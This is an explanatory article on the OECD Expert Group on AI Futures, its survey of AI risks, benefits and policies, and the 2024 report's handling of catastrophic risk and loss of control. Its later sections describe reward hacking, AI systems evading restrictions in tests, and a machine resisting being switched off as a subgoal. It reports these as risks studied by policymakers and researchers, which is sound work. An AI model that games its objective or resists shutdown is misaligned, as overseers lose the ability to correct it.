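# The OECD Expert Group on AI Futures and its 2024 report on future AI risks

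## What is the OECD Expert Group on AI Futures, and who belongs to it?

The OECD Expert Group on AI Futures is a panel of specialists from universities, companies, governments and civil society organisations. Since July 2023 it has advised the OECD on the benefits and risks that artificial intelligence (AI) may bring over the medium and long term. The OECD drew on members' views, including their survey answers, for *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), which sets out ten priority benefits, ten priority risks and ten policy priorities.

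The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body of 38 countries, most of them rich democracies. National officials meet in its committees and working parties to compare policies, and a permanent staff, the Secretariat, does the research and drafting. The OECD cannot pass laws, but its advice on AI is influential because the governments that receive it help to shape it and because other bodies have built on it. In May 2019, according to the OECD, its member countries adopted the OECD AI Principles, a non-binding recommendation on trustworthy AI and the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A month later the leaders of the G20, a forum of large economies, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's, and countries outside the organisation have since adopted the OECD's version.

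### From a closed workshop to a standing group

The OECD Secretariat was asking about extreme AI risk before the group existed. On 20 October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, two of its units brought together eleven outside experts and nine OECD staff for a closed workshop. It was part of an OECD project on "Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks". Existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term prospects. The attendance list includes two researchers from DeepMind, the governance lead of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Several others worked at institutes focused on catastrophe, such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

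These experts agreed that future AI could produce critical risks, some of them possibly existential, and that governments should pay attention. They thought narrow systems could pose such risks too, not only artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for machines at or above human level across a broad range of tasks. Because many of the risks grow continuously with capability and deployment, they thought governments should act before the risks escalated. Their examples included AI in weapons (cyber weapons in particular), mass manipulation, unreliable systems in chemical or nuclear plants, and job losses that might hit programmers before low-wage workers. They expected an important milestone when developers combined large pretrained models with reinforcement learning, which is training by reward and penalty, and let the resulting systems act on the internet. By 2026 the OECD had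 a separate expert group on agentic AI, which covers systems of roughly this kind.

The experts advised governments to measure AI progress, track incidents, and stop a handful of companies from gaining so much power that they were accountable to nobody for their decisions. They also wanted governments to begin discussing extreme risks without neglecting medium-term ones. They saw a role for the OECD as a neutral authority that would assess levels of risk and collect good safety practices. Their agreement is weak evidence of what the wider field believed in 2022. The OECD noted under the attendance list that these were experts focused on long-term risks, and it promised to seek broader input.

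It did so the following spring. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, had asked the OECD to look into generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. On 31 May 2023 the same two parts of the Secretariat held an online roundtable with 14 experts and the three people who would chair the new group. The OECD's published summary, *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI*, shows that the organisers drew on candidates for membership, so the event served as a trial run for the group. None of the eleven outsiders from October took part. The participants included people from standards bodies, a digital-rights organisation and the University of Pretoria. The questions were more immediate than in October: whether governments should control the release of powerful models, how regulators might experiment, and how to compare generative AI with human workers. Some participants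 wanted independent testing and objected to companies testing their own systems in isolation. Written contributions included a warning against bulky regulatory regimes that would stifle innovation.

Seven of the October experts and eight of the May participants are on the attendance list for the Expert Group's first meeting, on 13 July 2023. The group thus brought together people from two sets that the OECD had previously consulted separately.

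In the founding concept note, the OECD gave the group five subjects: milestones in advanced AI, medium- and long-term benefits and risks, policies to steer the outcome, the future course of present-day systems, and best practices in AI safety. It also asked the group to consider AGI, reasoning that experts broadly agree on the need to plan for it even though they disagree on its likelihood and timing. The members who met in July generally supported the plan but disagreed over how much attention AGI and existential risk deserved relative to present harms. According to the OECD summary of the meeting, the group would first take stock of possible risks, benefits and policies, then choose the most important, build scenarios around them, look for gaps in current governance and make recommendations to governments. Members also asked the OECD to record their disagreements rather than water down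 their views into a moderate consensus.

### The co-chairs

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and directs the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which studies how to build AI systems that reliably serve human interests. Francesca Rossi is IBM's global leader for AI ethics and an IBM Fellow, the company's highest technical rank. The third co-chair, Michael Schönstein, is a German civil servant. He was head of strategic foresight and analysis at the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs when the OECD recruited him, and had earlier worked for the OECD as an economist, according to *Michael Schönstein*, a speaker profile from Progressive Governance. In 2023 he moved to the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's office, to run general digital policy. The roundtable summary of May 2023 lists him in both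 posts. His old ministry supported the OECD programme on AI and work, which included some of the early foresight studies.

The group's three co-chairs come from academia, industry and government. In its terms of reference for experts, the OECD (2024) also calls for a balance of co-chairs that includes civil society, but none of the three represents a campaigning or consumer organisation.

It is uncertain whether all three still chair the group in December 2026. The OECD (2025) named them together in its summary of the group's seventh meeting, on 17 March 2025, but later evidence is indirect. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) thanked the Expert Group's members for comments and listed Russell among the outside contributors, which suggests that the group was still active in the second half of 2025. Rossi co-wrote a post on agentic AI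 for the OECD's AI website in 2026.

### The members

At its launch the group had 54 experts from at least 21 countries, about a third of them women. The attendance list for the first meeting also has 54 names, four of them OECD staff, so the number of outside experts may have been closer to 50. By June 2024 the group had grown to more than 65. Several members told the OECD that the group's size left too little time for everyone to contribute properly, and they proposed smaller sub-groups.

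The names below, with the posts their holders had in July 2023, give an idea of the range.

| Member | Post in July 2023 | Field or organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Founder and scientific director, Mila | Pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind current AI |
| Toby Ord | Senior research fellow, University of Oxford | Philosopher of existential risk |
| Holden Karnofsky | Director of AI strategy, Open Philanthropy | Large funder of AI safety research |
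| Helen Toner | Director of strategy, Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Think tank on technology and security |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Responsible AI fellow, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center | Auditing of algorithms for harm and bias |
| Sarah Myers West | Managing director, AI Now Institute | Research critical of the technology industry's power |
| Daniel Leufer | Senior policy analyst, Access Now | Digital rights |
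| Jade Leung | Governance lead, OpenAI | AI developer |
| Nicklas Lundblad | Head of global policy and public affairs, DeepMind | AI developer |
| Laurens van der Maaten | Senior research director, Meta AI | AI developer |
| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer, Microsoft | Software company and AI developer |
| Juha Heikkilä | Head of unit for robotics, European Commission | Executive of the European Union |

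Ord and Karnofsky had spent years on the possibility that AI might end or permanently cripple human civilisation. Myers West and Leufer came from organisations better known for work on surveillance, corporate power and discrimination, and people in those fields often suspect that talk of extinction distracts from harms already under way. In the post announcing the group on the OECD website, the co-chairs said they had sought diversity in gender, geography and subject, and also in "positions on current debates in the AI community". The organisers picked members to represent a spread of opinion, so the average scores in the later survey depend on whom they invited and are not an estimate of what AI researchers in general think.

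The group was weaker on geographic diversity. Nobody on the first attendance list gave an employer in Africa, Latin America, China or India. At that meeting, some members warned of an arrangement in which the OECD sets standards and developing countries merely follow them.

### How the group works

Two parts of the Secretariat run the group: the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, which analyses AI policy for governments, and the Strategic Foresight Unit, in the office of the OECD's Secretary-General. Strategic foresight is a set of methods for preparing policy for several possible futures without predicting which will occur. Practitioners scan for early signs of change, map the forces that drive it, and build a few contrasting scenarios that officials can use to test policies. Hobbs and colleagues used these methods for their paper on AI in 2030, so they assigned no probabilities to their scenarios.

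According to the concept note, the group would meet for 90 minutes, usually online, every six to eight weeks. In practice, the seventh meeting came twenty months after the first, an average gap of more than three months, though members also answered questionnaires and commented on drafts in between. They meet under the Chatham House Rule, which allows those present to report what they heard but not who said it. The OECD follows the same rule in its published meeting summaries. This presumably lets company staff and civil servants speak more freely, but a reader who sees that "one member" doubted AGI cannot tell whether that member works for an AI company or is one of its critics.

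Under the terms of reference that cover all of the OECD's AI expert groups, the groups are advisory and are not official OECD bodies. Their members are unpaid volunteers who do not represent the organisation and cannot issue guidance in its name. Governments and stakeholder bodies for business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community nominate candidates, the co-chairs decide whom to invite, and the Secretariat can propose others to fill gaps. Membership lasts a year and is renewable. The co-chairs aim for full consensus, meaning that nobody speaks against a text, but can accept "rough consensus", in which at least half the participants plus one agree. If the group reaches neither, the Secretariat may still use the discussion in a report, provided it describes the disagreement neutrally. Members with a conflict of interest can choose to withdraw from the discussion concerned,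 which is a fairly light safeguard for a group that includes employees of the companies whose products it assesses.

The Secretariat writes the reports, and governments see them before the public does. In June 2024 Rossi invited members to comment on the draft of what became the 2024 report. The Secretariat was to incorporate their comments and send the text to the Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance, the official body in which national delegates oversee the OECD's AI work. The report would be published after that review. Its final wording and omissions therefore can't be attributed to the experts alone.

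The structure above the Expert Group changed in July 2024, when the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) merged with the OECD's AI programme. Fifteen founding members had launched GPAI in 2020 as an intergovernmental initiative with a secretariat at the OECD. The hosting agreement was due to lapse at the end of 2023, and GPAI's members failed to agree on a new one. They extended it by six months and then, as GPAI (2024) describes in its concept note, chose to combine with the OECD programme under the GPAI name. The merger gave countries such as India, Brazil and Senegal equal standing with OECD members and combined the two organisations' expert networks. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* now lists 46 member countries, the European Union and more than 500 experts.

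Under the merged rules, the Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts and takes it first to a Steering Group and then to the Plenary, where all member governments sit. The Secretariat then writes the full document, again consulting the experts, and the Plenary must approve and declassify it before release. The Plenary decides by consensus, so a single determined government can delay a document. Co-chairs of the expert groups may attend and speak but cannot vote.

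At a meeting in June 2024, members generally agreed to limit the group to future-oriented questions and leave present-day ones to the OECD's other expert groups. They were also wary of repeating the work of the new government AI safety institutes. When a member asked for more attention to national security, the Secretariat replied that the OECD's remit does not include defence, which leaves little room for recommendations on it. However, the co-chairs had listed defence among the members' fields of expertise when they announced the group, and AI in weapons systems was first on the list of dangers drawn up at the October 2022 workshop.

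## How were the priorities chosen, and what came out on top?

The OECD arrived at three lists of ten by asking the Expert Group's members to score a much longer list. The Secretariat collected possible benefits, risks and policies from its own research and from earlier events and roundtables. Members discussed the idea of a survey at their first meeting, then suggested items and checked the draft in writing. According to the OECD's summary of the second meeting, in September 2023, the resulting list had 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 "solutions", meaning policies that might secure the benefits or limit the risks. From August 2023, members gave every item two scores from 0 to 10.

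### How the scoring worked

The first score was for importance, meaning how much governments should focus on the item. The OECD told members to weigh both the size of the possible effects and their probability. A 2 meant an issue of marginal importance, a 6 meant an important issue that was not among the most important, and an 8 meant one of the most important issues. A 10 meant the most important issue of all, so read literally, each member could give only one.

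A single importance score combines separate judgments. Two members might both give an AI-assisted attack on a power grid a 7, one because they think it is likely but would do limited damage, the other because they think it is unlikely but would be disastrous. When two members score a risk 3 and 9, the scores don't show whether they disagree about the damage, the likelihood, or whether governments are best placed to deal with it.

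The second score, actionability, measured how far a group of like-minded countries could affect the item, with a suggested horizon of 10 to 20 years. Members had to assume that the political will existed. A 0 meant that governments could do nothing useful even together. A 5 meant that they might succeed only in part, or only with unusually large resources or a high level of global collaboration. A 10 meant that like-minded governments were almost certain to deal with nearly the whole problem by themselves. Assuming political will makes some problems look easier than they are, because governments often lack it, particularly for measures that would slow down their own AI companies.

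The Secretariat plotted the items on a graph with four quadrants, and it later gave three of the quadrants more cautious names.

| Importance | Actionability | Original name | Later name |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low-hanging fruit | Policy opportunities |
| High | Low | Dedicated attention needed | Heightened attention needed |
| Low | High | Nice to haves | Nice to haves |
| Low | Low | Not worth it | Not high priority |

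Because the membership was so mixed, the Secretariat also calculated each item's variance, which measures how widely the scores are spread. Variance is the average of the squared differences between each score and the average score.

In an invented example, five members score two risks for importance. They give the first risk 10, 10, 10, 2 and 2, and the second 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6. Both risks average 6.8. For the first risk, the squared distances from the average are 10.24 three times and 23.04 twice, so the variance is 15.36. For the second, they are 0.04 four times and 0.64 once, so the variance is 0.16.

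On the OECD's scale, 6.8 lies between "important" and "among the most important". All five members see the second risk roughly that way, but three consider the first risk the most important issue governments face and two consider it marginal. An official who saw only the average would not learn of this disagreement. Extreme AI risks probably produced similar splits in the real survey, since members had disagreed from their first meeting about how much attention such risks deserved.

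### From the scores to the top tens

The OECD left the scores out of its September summary because further answers arrived after the meeting and changed them. By June 2024 the lists had shrunk slightly, to 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options. According to the OECD's record, Rossi told members that month that the draft report gave priority to the "top 10 most important items" of each kind. Her description suggests that the Secretariat selected by importance alone. If so, an item could enter the top ten even if respondents rated it low on actionability or disagreed widely about it.

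In *AI's potential futures*, a web post about the report, the OECD numbers the items in each list but does not describe the numbers as ranks. Cyberattacks come first among the risks and inequality last, but this order is not evidence that members thought cyberattacks the gravest danger. Neither the post nor the abstract on the OECD's website includes the scores or the number of members who answered, so readers of those pages cannot tell how narrowly the eleventh risk missed the list. The margin may have been small. If 40 members answered, one member changing a score from 2 to 10 would have raised that item's average by 0.2.

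The top ten was also more selective in some categories than in others. Nearly half of the 21 benefits made the list, compared with about a quarter of the risks and fewer than one in six of the policies.

The Secretariat used actionability as a filter when it prepared scenarios for the group's November 2023 meeting. Hamish Hobbs of the Strategic Foresight Unit took the top fifth of items by importance and kept those in the upper half for actionability. The OECD reports that he drew six undesirable futures from these: weak governance of high-risk models, a lack of technical tools for safe and ethical AI, frequent misuse by malicious actors, an international race to the bottom, benefits that go to a select few, and harmful concentrations of power. All six reappear in some form among the ten risks published fourteen months later, so the late answers and redrafting don't seem to have changed the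 main themes.

### What members thought was wrong with the survey

Members generally liked the design, but some found the questionnaire long and said the OECD might have to shorten it before using it with a wider audience. Its length may also have affected the group's answers, since people giving 262 scores are unlikely to think hard about each one.

Others objected that the Secretariat had asked much more about the effects of AI than about the speed of progress. Speed matters because people and institutions cope better with gradual change. If a country loses a tenth of its clerical jobs over twenty years, most of the workers can retire or retrain, but if it loses them in two years, many cannot. A single importance score does not distinguish between these cases. The Secretariat replied that it would run a forecasting exercise with more attention to time horizons, and by June 2024 it was preparing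 one with a company called Hypermind. A related complaint was that the effects depend on how well individuals learn and adapt and on how capable institutions are, and members had to make their own assumptions about both.

The most damaging criticism, which the OECD attributes to some members, was that people favour what they already know. AI safety is a subject that an expert can grasp, and some items on it had scored strongly. These members thought the same bias might explain why risks had scored somewhat higher for importance than benefits. If they were right, the survey was weakest at looking beyond present concerns, which was what the OECD had set up the group to do. The OECD's post describes all ten priority risks as "present today", which fits their suspicion. But risks may also have scored higher because the OECD had asked how much governments should focus on each item, and companies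 already have commercial reasons to pursue many of the benefits. The Secretariat responded by promising narrower work later, built around hypothetical scenarios that would help members imagine unfamiliar conditions.

Members also worried that readers would mistake low actionability for low priority. A low score means only that experts expect action to be difficult, and a serious problem that is hard to solve may need more effort than an easy one. The Secretariat agreed to explain this when it published the results. Some members wanted separate scores for sustainable funding, which the OECD had included in actionability, and for adoption by cities, businesses and communities, which it had not mentioned.

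Members asked for more work on their disagreements. They suggested repeating the survey to see whether opinions had changed, and using the Oxford Process, in which scholars debate a controversy until they agree on a fair description of what divides them. The Secretariat said it would consider repeating the survey, and that members could check drafts to make sure they described the debates fairly.

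### The ten priority risks

| Risk | What the OECD fears |
|---|---|
| Increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks | AI automates attacks and lets people with less expertise carry them out. |
| Manipulation, disinformation and fraud | Fabricated text, images and video become hard to tell from real ones, and trust in the media and democracy declines. |
| Competitive race dynamics | Companies and countries put speed before safety. |
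| Misaligned objectives | AI systems pursue goals that differ from what people intend or value. |
| Concentration of power | A few companies in a few countries dominate AI and turn this into wider economic or political power. |
| Incidents in critical systems | Failures in healthcare, transport, finance or energy cost lives and money. |
| Invasive surveillance | Facial recognition and real-time censorship undermine personal freedom. |
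| Governments' inability to keep up | Regulation lags behind the technology, and responsibilities remain unclear. |
| Opacity and weak accountability | People cannot explain a system's decisions, so they struggle to find and correct harmful behaviour. |
| Worsened inequality and poverty | Rich people and countries use AI more readily and pull further ahead. |

The list mixes direct harms, such as surveillance and accidents in hospitals, with problems that mainly make other harms more likely, such as a race between developers, outpaced regulators and opaque models. The OECD calls opacity a cross-cutting risk. This mix makes the importance scores hard to compare. A member who gave race dynamics a 9 may have been thinking of the accidents a race would cause, and may also have scored those accidents separately.

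Cyberattacks are the clearest case of an existing danger that AI increases. An attacker has to find a weakness in a network, write code to exploit it, and often trick an employee into revealing a password. Each step used to take skill and time. AI can find weaknesses in systems such as energy grids and write convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving away access. This allows more people to attempt attacks and skilled attackers to attempt more of them. The OECD lists national security, infrastructure and trust in digital systems among the things at stake. Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair weaknesses first, so much depends on how quickly the operators of old equipment install the repairs. The risk also depends on how developers release their models. The OECD noted in *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024) that openly released models speed up innovation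 but may have weak or no safeguards against misuse.

Race dynamics can lead to a bad result even if every developer would like to be careful. Imagine two companies that would both be better off if both spent six months testing their new models. If only one tests, it loses customers to the other. If neither tests, neither falls behind. Each company therefore does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does, and the public gets two poorly tested products. A rule that binds both companies removes the problem. Bueno de Mesquita suggests in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may sometimes favour regulation of their own industry because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace.

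The OECD applies the same reasoning to countries, where the solution is harder because no regulator has authority over them all. It recommends that governments cooperate on global safety standards. The survey's definition of actionability fits this problem poorly because members had to estimate what like-minded countries could achieve. If a rival outside that group refuses to join, its developers can continue to cut corners, and developers inside the group will feel pressure to follow.

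Concentration of power starts with the cost of training an advanced model, which takes large amounts of specialised computing power ("compute"), data and scarce talent. Only wealthy companies and some governments can pay for all three, so smaller firms build their products on models that others own. The OECD warned that this may make them dependent on the owners, that the supply chain for computer chips is highly concentrated, and that public bodies increasingly lack the compute to train advanced models. In June 2024, members of the Expert Group told the OECD that whoever controls compute has an outsized influence on the technology's direction. One member thought the shift from universities to companies had already made research less creative.

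Competition authorities have dealt with dominant firms before. According to the OECD, some experts also argue that those who control key AI systems could use their position to gain political power, possibly leading to mass surveillance or authoritarian rule. There is less evidence for this claim than for market concentration. Anyone can observe the cost of training and the small number of leading developers, but the step from market dominance to political domination is a conjecture.

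Measures against one of these risks can make another worse. A single dominant developer would have no rivals to race against, but it would hold the kind of power that the OECD fears. Releasing models openly spreads that power more widely, but it also gives cybercriminals access to capable models. The study described by the University of Chicago covers restrictions on computing resources, industry consolidation, public investment and government participation in AI development, and it found that the effects of such policies are often complex and interconnected.

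### The ten priority benefits

The benefits are broader and less surprising. The OECD expects AI to speed up scientific discovery, as AlphaFold has already done by predicting protein structures, and to raise productivity and economic growth. It hopes for progress on poverty, inequality and global problems such as climate change. The list also includes better forecasting and decision-making, better production and distribution of information, and more personalised healthcare and education. The remaining three benefits are better jobs, with fewer repetitive and dangerous tasks; more power for citizens and civil society groups to act; and more transparent and accountable institutions.

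The OECD gives figures for economic growth from AI, but their wide range shows how uncertain they are. Some estimates put the gain at between 1% and 7% of global GDP by 2033. A speculative estimate is that the world economy could grow tenfold over several decades if developers create AGI.

Inequality is on both lists because AI may reduce it or make it worse. The OECD explains that the gains from AI could do much to relieve poverty if they are widely shared, and that AI could help farmers in developing countries increase their yields. Without deliberate policy, the richest people and countries may take most of the gains. Poverty can also fall while inequality rises, for example if a poor farmer's income doubles while a wealthy investor's triples. The effects on jobs are similarly mixed, since AI can take over dull tasks but employers can also use it to monitor workers.

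### The ten policy priorities and the gaps

The OECD also reviewed existing policy to see where governments had begun to act and where gaps remained. Four of its ten priorities concern the conduct of the companies that build and use AI. The OECD recommends that governments set clear rules, above all on liability, which determines who pays when an AI system causes harm. They should also draw "red lines" by banning uses that severely infringe human rights or are prone to misuse. They should require developers to disclose how they built and tested their models, especially for high-risk applications. They should ensure that organisations manage risks from before a system's release until it goes out of service.

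Red lines in this sense are much narrower than a halt to AI development. The OECD reports that members at the September 2023 meeting seemed to agree that a full ban on advanced AI would do harm and that controlled release might do good. Current practice falls short of the priority on disclosure. The OECD observed that developers of large models may withhold key information for business or technical reasons, and that customers who can access a model only through an online interface cannot inspect some of its properties.

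Two more priorities are to reduce race dynamics and to invest in research on AI safety, including ways to explain a model's decisions and test it for dangerous capabilities. Members disagreed about how much weight to give safety. One wanted governance of AI's broad effects on society to come before narrower safety questions, partly because countries in the Global South have different needs. Another replied that governments need safety research to regulate well.

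The last four priorities are to prepare workers for disruption, empower civil society, prevent excessive concentration of power, and direct policy at specific benefits such as better healthcare. The recommendations on power include fair competition, stronger regulators, and publicly available technology. One member of the group had said that a capable regulator needs technical staff and money, legal authority to impose penalties, enough international cooperation to stop companies from moving elsewhere, and political support. Another thought that laws not written for AI, such as data protection laws, might be the most effective tools against some harms.

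The OECD found that governments had made a start in some areas, including foresight, but needed to invest more. Another gap concerns jobs. Retraining, the usual remedy for displaced workers, assumes that there are other jobs for them to take. The OECD says policymakers should give more thought to long-term scenarios in which highly advanced AI displaces so much labour that it fundamentally changes wages and employment.

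While the report was in draft, members also pointed out that most rules and voluntary commitments apply to the companies that develop AI and largely leave out the firms that rent them computing power. One member compared these firms to banks, which can suspend a customer's card when a payment looks fraudulent, and asked the OECD whether compute providers could similarly step in when they see warning signs.

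## How did the report and the co-chairs treat catastrophic risk and loss of control?

The OECD's post about the 2024 report uses the word "catastrophic" once, in the entry on misaligned objectives. The OECD explains that misalignment is hard to avoid because people struggle to specify an objective that captures everything they want. Its example is a hiring tool that learns from past decisions and repeats their discrimination. The OECD adds that misalignment could do harm, "including possible catastrophic consequences", particularly as AI becomes more autonomous and more embedded in society.

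The post does not describe such a catastrophe or mention extinction or existential risk, although the OECD (2023) had held its October 2022 workshop under a project on that subject. AGI comes up only among the benefits, in the most speculative estimate of economic growth. In the report's abstract, the OECD gives five of the ten risks as examples but leaves out misaligned objectives. It also recommends there that governments invest in AI safety, without mentioning that misalignment is one of the reasons.

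Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an advanced AI system, is not one of the ten risks, although the Secretariat asked about it. In *The future of artificial intelligence*, the OECD reports that members rated it in 2023 as both one of the most important and one of the least important risks. The OECD gave no scores there, but members presumably split into camps. Low scores from one camp could have kept it out of the top ten even if the other camp put it near the top.

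Members agreed more about the technical problem. They ranked the lack of robust methods for aligning AI systems' outputs with human values among the most important future risks. The two results are compatible, since a misaligned system can do damage even when people can still switch it off.

### From a biased hiring tool to a catastrophe

The hiring tool is such a case. A company wants to hire people who will do the job well. A résumé doesn't show that, so the company's engineers use something they can measure instead, which is whom its managers hired in the past. They train a model to give high scores to similar résumés. If the managers favoured men, the model will pick up on whatever distinguishes men's résumés, such as certain sports clubs, even if the engineers delete the applicant's sex. The model does well on the objective the engineers gave it, so this is not a malfunction. A more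 capable model would not solve the problem, because it would predict the managers' past choices, including the prejudiced ones, more accurately.

This tool only makes predictions, however, and takes no action to raise its own score. The danger is greater with a system that acts to increase some quantity, such as a social media feed designed to maximise engagement. Articles with extreme views keep people reading, so the system promotes them, though readers may be better off with more balanced ones. The OECD gives this as an example of reward hacking, in which a system finds an unforeseen and possibly harmful way to score well.

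In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a former student of Russell's, studied what happens as such a system optimises harder. They assumed that designers cannot in practice write down everything they care about, so the system pursues a proxy, an objective that includes only some of the features people value. According to Stanford HAI's (2024) summary of the result, optimising the proxy eventually leads to arbitrarily bad states under mild assumptions.

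In a hypothetical example, a feed has ten units of space to divide between engaging material, *a*, and accurate material, *b*, so *a* + *b* = 10. Readers value both, but each extra unit of either adds less benefit than the one before. Their true benefit is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The company measures only engagement, ln *a*.

| Engaging material (*a*) | Accurate material (*b*) | Measured score | True benefit |
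|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

As engaging material rises from 1 unit to 5, the measured score and the true benefit to readers both rise. After that, the score keeps rising while the true benefit falls. The last step in the table adds 0.01 to the score and lowers the true benefit by 4.60. A weak optimiser might never have got that far, but a strong one will keep cutting accurate material for tiny gains in the score, and the true benefit falls without limit as *b* approaches zero.

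The example assumes that the measured and unmeasured features compete for the same resource and that the possible loss is unlimited. The second assumption doesn't hold for the hiring tool. At worst, it rejects every good applicant from some group at one company, which is unjust but not a catastrophe. To cause a catastrophe, the system would have to control essentials such as electricity or food supplies and act with so little human review that errors build up before anyone notices. People would also have to be unable to correct it at that point.

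The inability to correct a misaligned system matters most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, at least in theory, a system with an incomplete objective still produces value if a person revises the objective at regular intervals. In the feed example, an editor would notice that accurate material had shrunk to one unit and add accuracy to the objective. Misalignment would then be a recurring nuisance, but it becomes far more dangerous if the editor can no longer make the change. The item that divided the group most sharply is therefore the one that would turn an ordinary design error into a disaster.

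The OECD describes two ways people could lose control of AI. If machines could improve themselves, their capabilities might grow faster than people could respond. A system might also develop subgoals, intermediate aims that serve its main objective. Almost any objective is easier to achieve while the system is running, so a machine might resist being switched off even if no one designed it to. The OECD cites Russell for this argument.

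The report also covers objections. AGI, which the OECD says is thought necessary for such scenarios, is hypothetical, and some experts say it may be so hard to build that misalignment is a premature concern without clear definitions. Research on the subject includes few peer-reviewed articles and lacks suitable modelling techniques. The OECD's sources for these criticisms date from 2021 and 2022, before companies were selling AI agents that act on the internet with little supervision. The formal result also doesn't depend on AGI. It requires an incomplete objective, strong optimisation and enough control over resources, all of which a fairly narrow system could have.

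### The disagreement inside the group

The OECD's concept note cited a "broad consensus among experts" on planning for AGI. That consensus predates the group's first meeting, so the phrase refers to experts in general. The OECD recorded that when members met in July 2023, they disagreed about AGI, including whether it is possible at all. Some also thought that governments tend to regulate hypothetical harms too early. One suggestion was to narrow disagreement about the likelihood of existential risks so that effective policy could follow.

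The note and the meeting are consistent, because a government can plan for a risk it considers unlikely while its advisers disagree about how much of the budget to spend on it.

People who worry about catastrophe often propose treaties like those on nuclear weapons. In September 2023, one member of the expert group objected that the comparison fails because AI's harms are invisible and embedded in society. According to the OECD, others replied that radiation is invisible too. Neither side discussed how easily inspectors can find and count the dangerous thing, which seems to me the more useful comparison for a treaty.

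By the June 2024 meeting, AGI came up throughout the discussion. Several participants wanted a dedicated workstream on it, covering alignment and the risk that people might struggle to retain control. They asked what governments should do if AGI arrived by 2027 or sooner, as some company leaders had predicted. Others said AGI already received too much attention, both from people predicting doom and from people predicting utopia. Some pointed out that it had no agreed definition. One member thought the subject worth discussing but did not want it to dominate, partly because large technology companies often promote it to secure funding.

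The point about funding is a reason to distrust company forecasts, but it is weak evidence about whether loss of control could happen. A company that expects strict regulation can also gain by playing the danger down. The lack of a definition is a more practical problem, because officials can't write a rule that applies to AGI if they can't tell which systems qualify. They could instead write rules about specific abilities, such as operating for days without supervision.

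Another participant wanted the group to rank risks by empirical evidence and study those with the most support. This would keep governments from spending effort on speculative risks. It would also give a low rank to any disaster that has not yet happened, however serious, because there is no direct evidence of a disaster until it occurs. A reasonable compromise is to count evidence of the steps leading up to one, such as systems that evade restrictions in tests.

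Two other proposals would have moved the discussion away from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. One member suggested studying "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities advance dramatically while familiar faults, such as made-up facts, remain. Some participants wanted more work on human-machine collaboration, either alongside AGI or instead of it. The OECD did not name the people who made these proposals.

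At the same meeting, Rossi presented the ideas that the co-chairs and the Secretariat had prepared for the group's second year. For loss of control, they proposed explaining the different sides of the debate to policymakers. This suited a group whose members had asked from the start not to have their differences watered down, and it meant the OECD would not have to say which side had the better case.

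In November 2024 Yoshua Bengio and Benjamin Prud'homme, of the Canadian research institute Mila, presented the draft International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI to the expert group. According to the OECD (2025), they attributed expert disagreement about some risks mainly to different expectations of how fast capabilities will advance. If that is right, much of the disagreement over loss of control is about timing, and part of it should be settled as time passes. Participants at the meeting also asked for a clear procedure for handling disagreement. One suggested publishing the distribution of members' answers instead of seeking consensus, which would suit a topic as divisive as loss of control.

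Emerj, the company of group member Daniel Faggella, who took part in the November meeting, published an account of it titled *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*. It describes some participants as concerned about losing human control, and the majority as hesitant to make it a near-term focus. This is an impression rather than a vote count, and the meeting was open to people from outside the group, but the account is consistent with the divided survey answers.

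Members found it easier to agree on policy than on AGI. According to the OECD, they agreed in 2023 that the most important measures included liability rules, red lines, research on evaluating AI systems, and controlled training and deployment of high-risk models. Moratoriums, bans on advanced AI and international declarations on AGI had less support. Controls on high-risk models could reduce the danger of catastrophe, and members could support them without believing in AGI. But these controls were less prominent in the ten policy priorities published in 2024. The closest priority is risk management throughout a system's life, and the OECD's description of it doesn't mention controlling training.

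The two camps are also closer than the argument over AGI suggests. Stanford HAI points out that Hadfield-Menell and Zhuang used their formal argument to call for broader participation in AI development as well as for AI safety. A rejected job applicant and someone who fears losing control of AI are both worried about a system whose objective leaves out their interests. In Hadfield-Menell and Zhuang's model, whatever the objective leaves out suffers, and designers are likely to leave out what matters to people they never consulted.

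### The co-chairs' own positions

The three co-chairs made one joint statement on catastrophic risk and loss of control, in the July 2023 post that announced the group. They wrote that expert opinions about AI's future range from a golden age to "an extinction-level risk", and the OECD table in the post lists "inability to control superhuman intelligence" among the potential risks. They also committed the group to identifying and mitigating risks from AGI. They did not say how likely they thought any of these outcomes were.

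Russell is much more explicit in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he argues that AI researchers made a foundational mistake by building machines to achieve fixed objectives. People cannot state their objectives completely, so a sufficiently capable machine of this kind will eventually pursue the wrong thing and have reason to prevent anyone from stopping it. He proposes machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but remain uncertain what those are, and learn about them from human behaviour.

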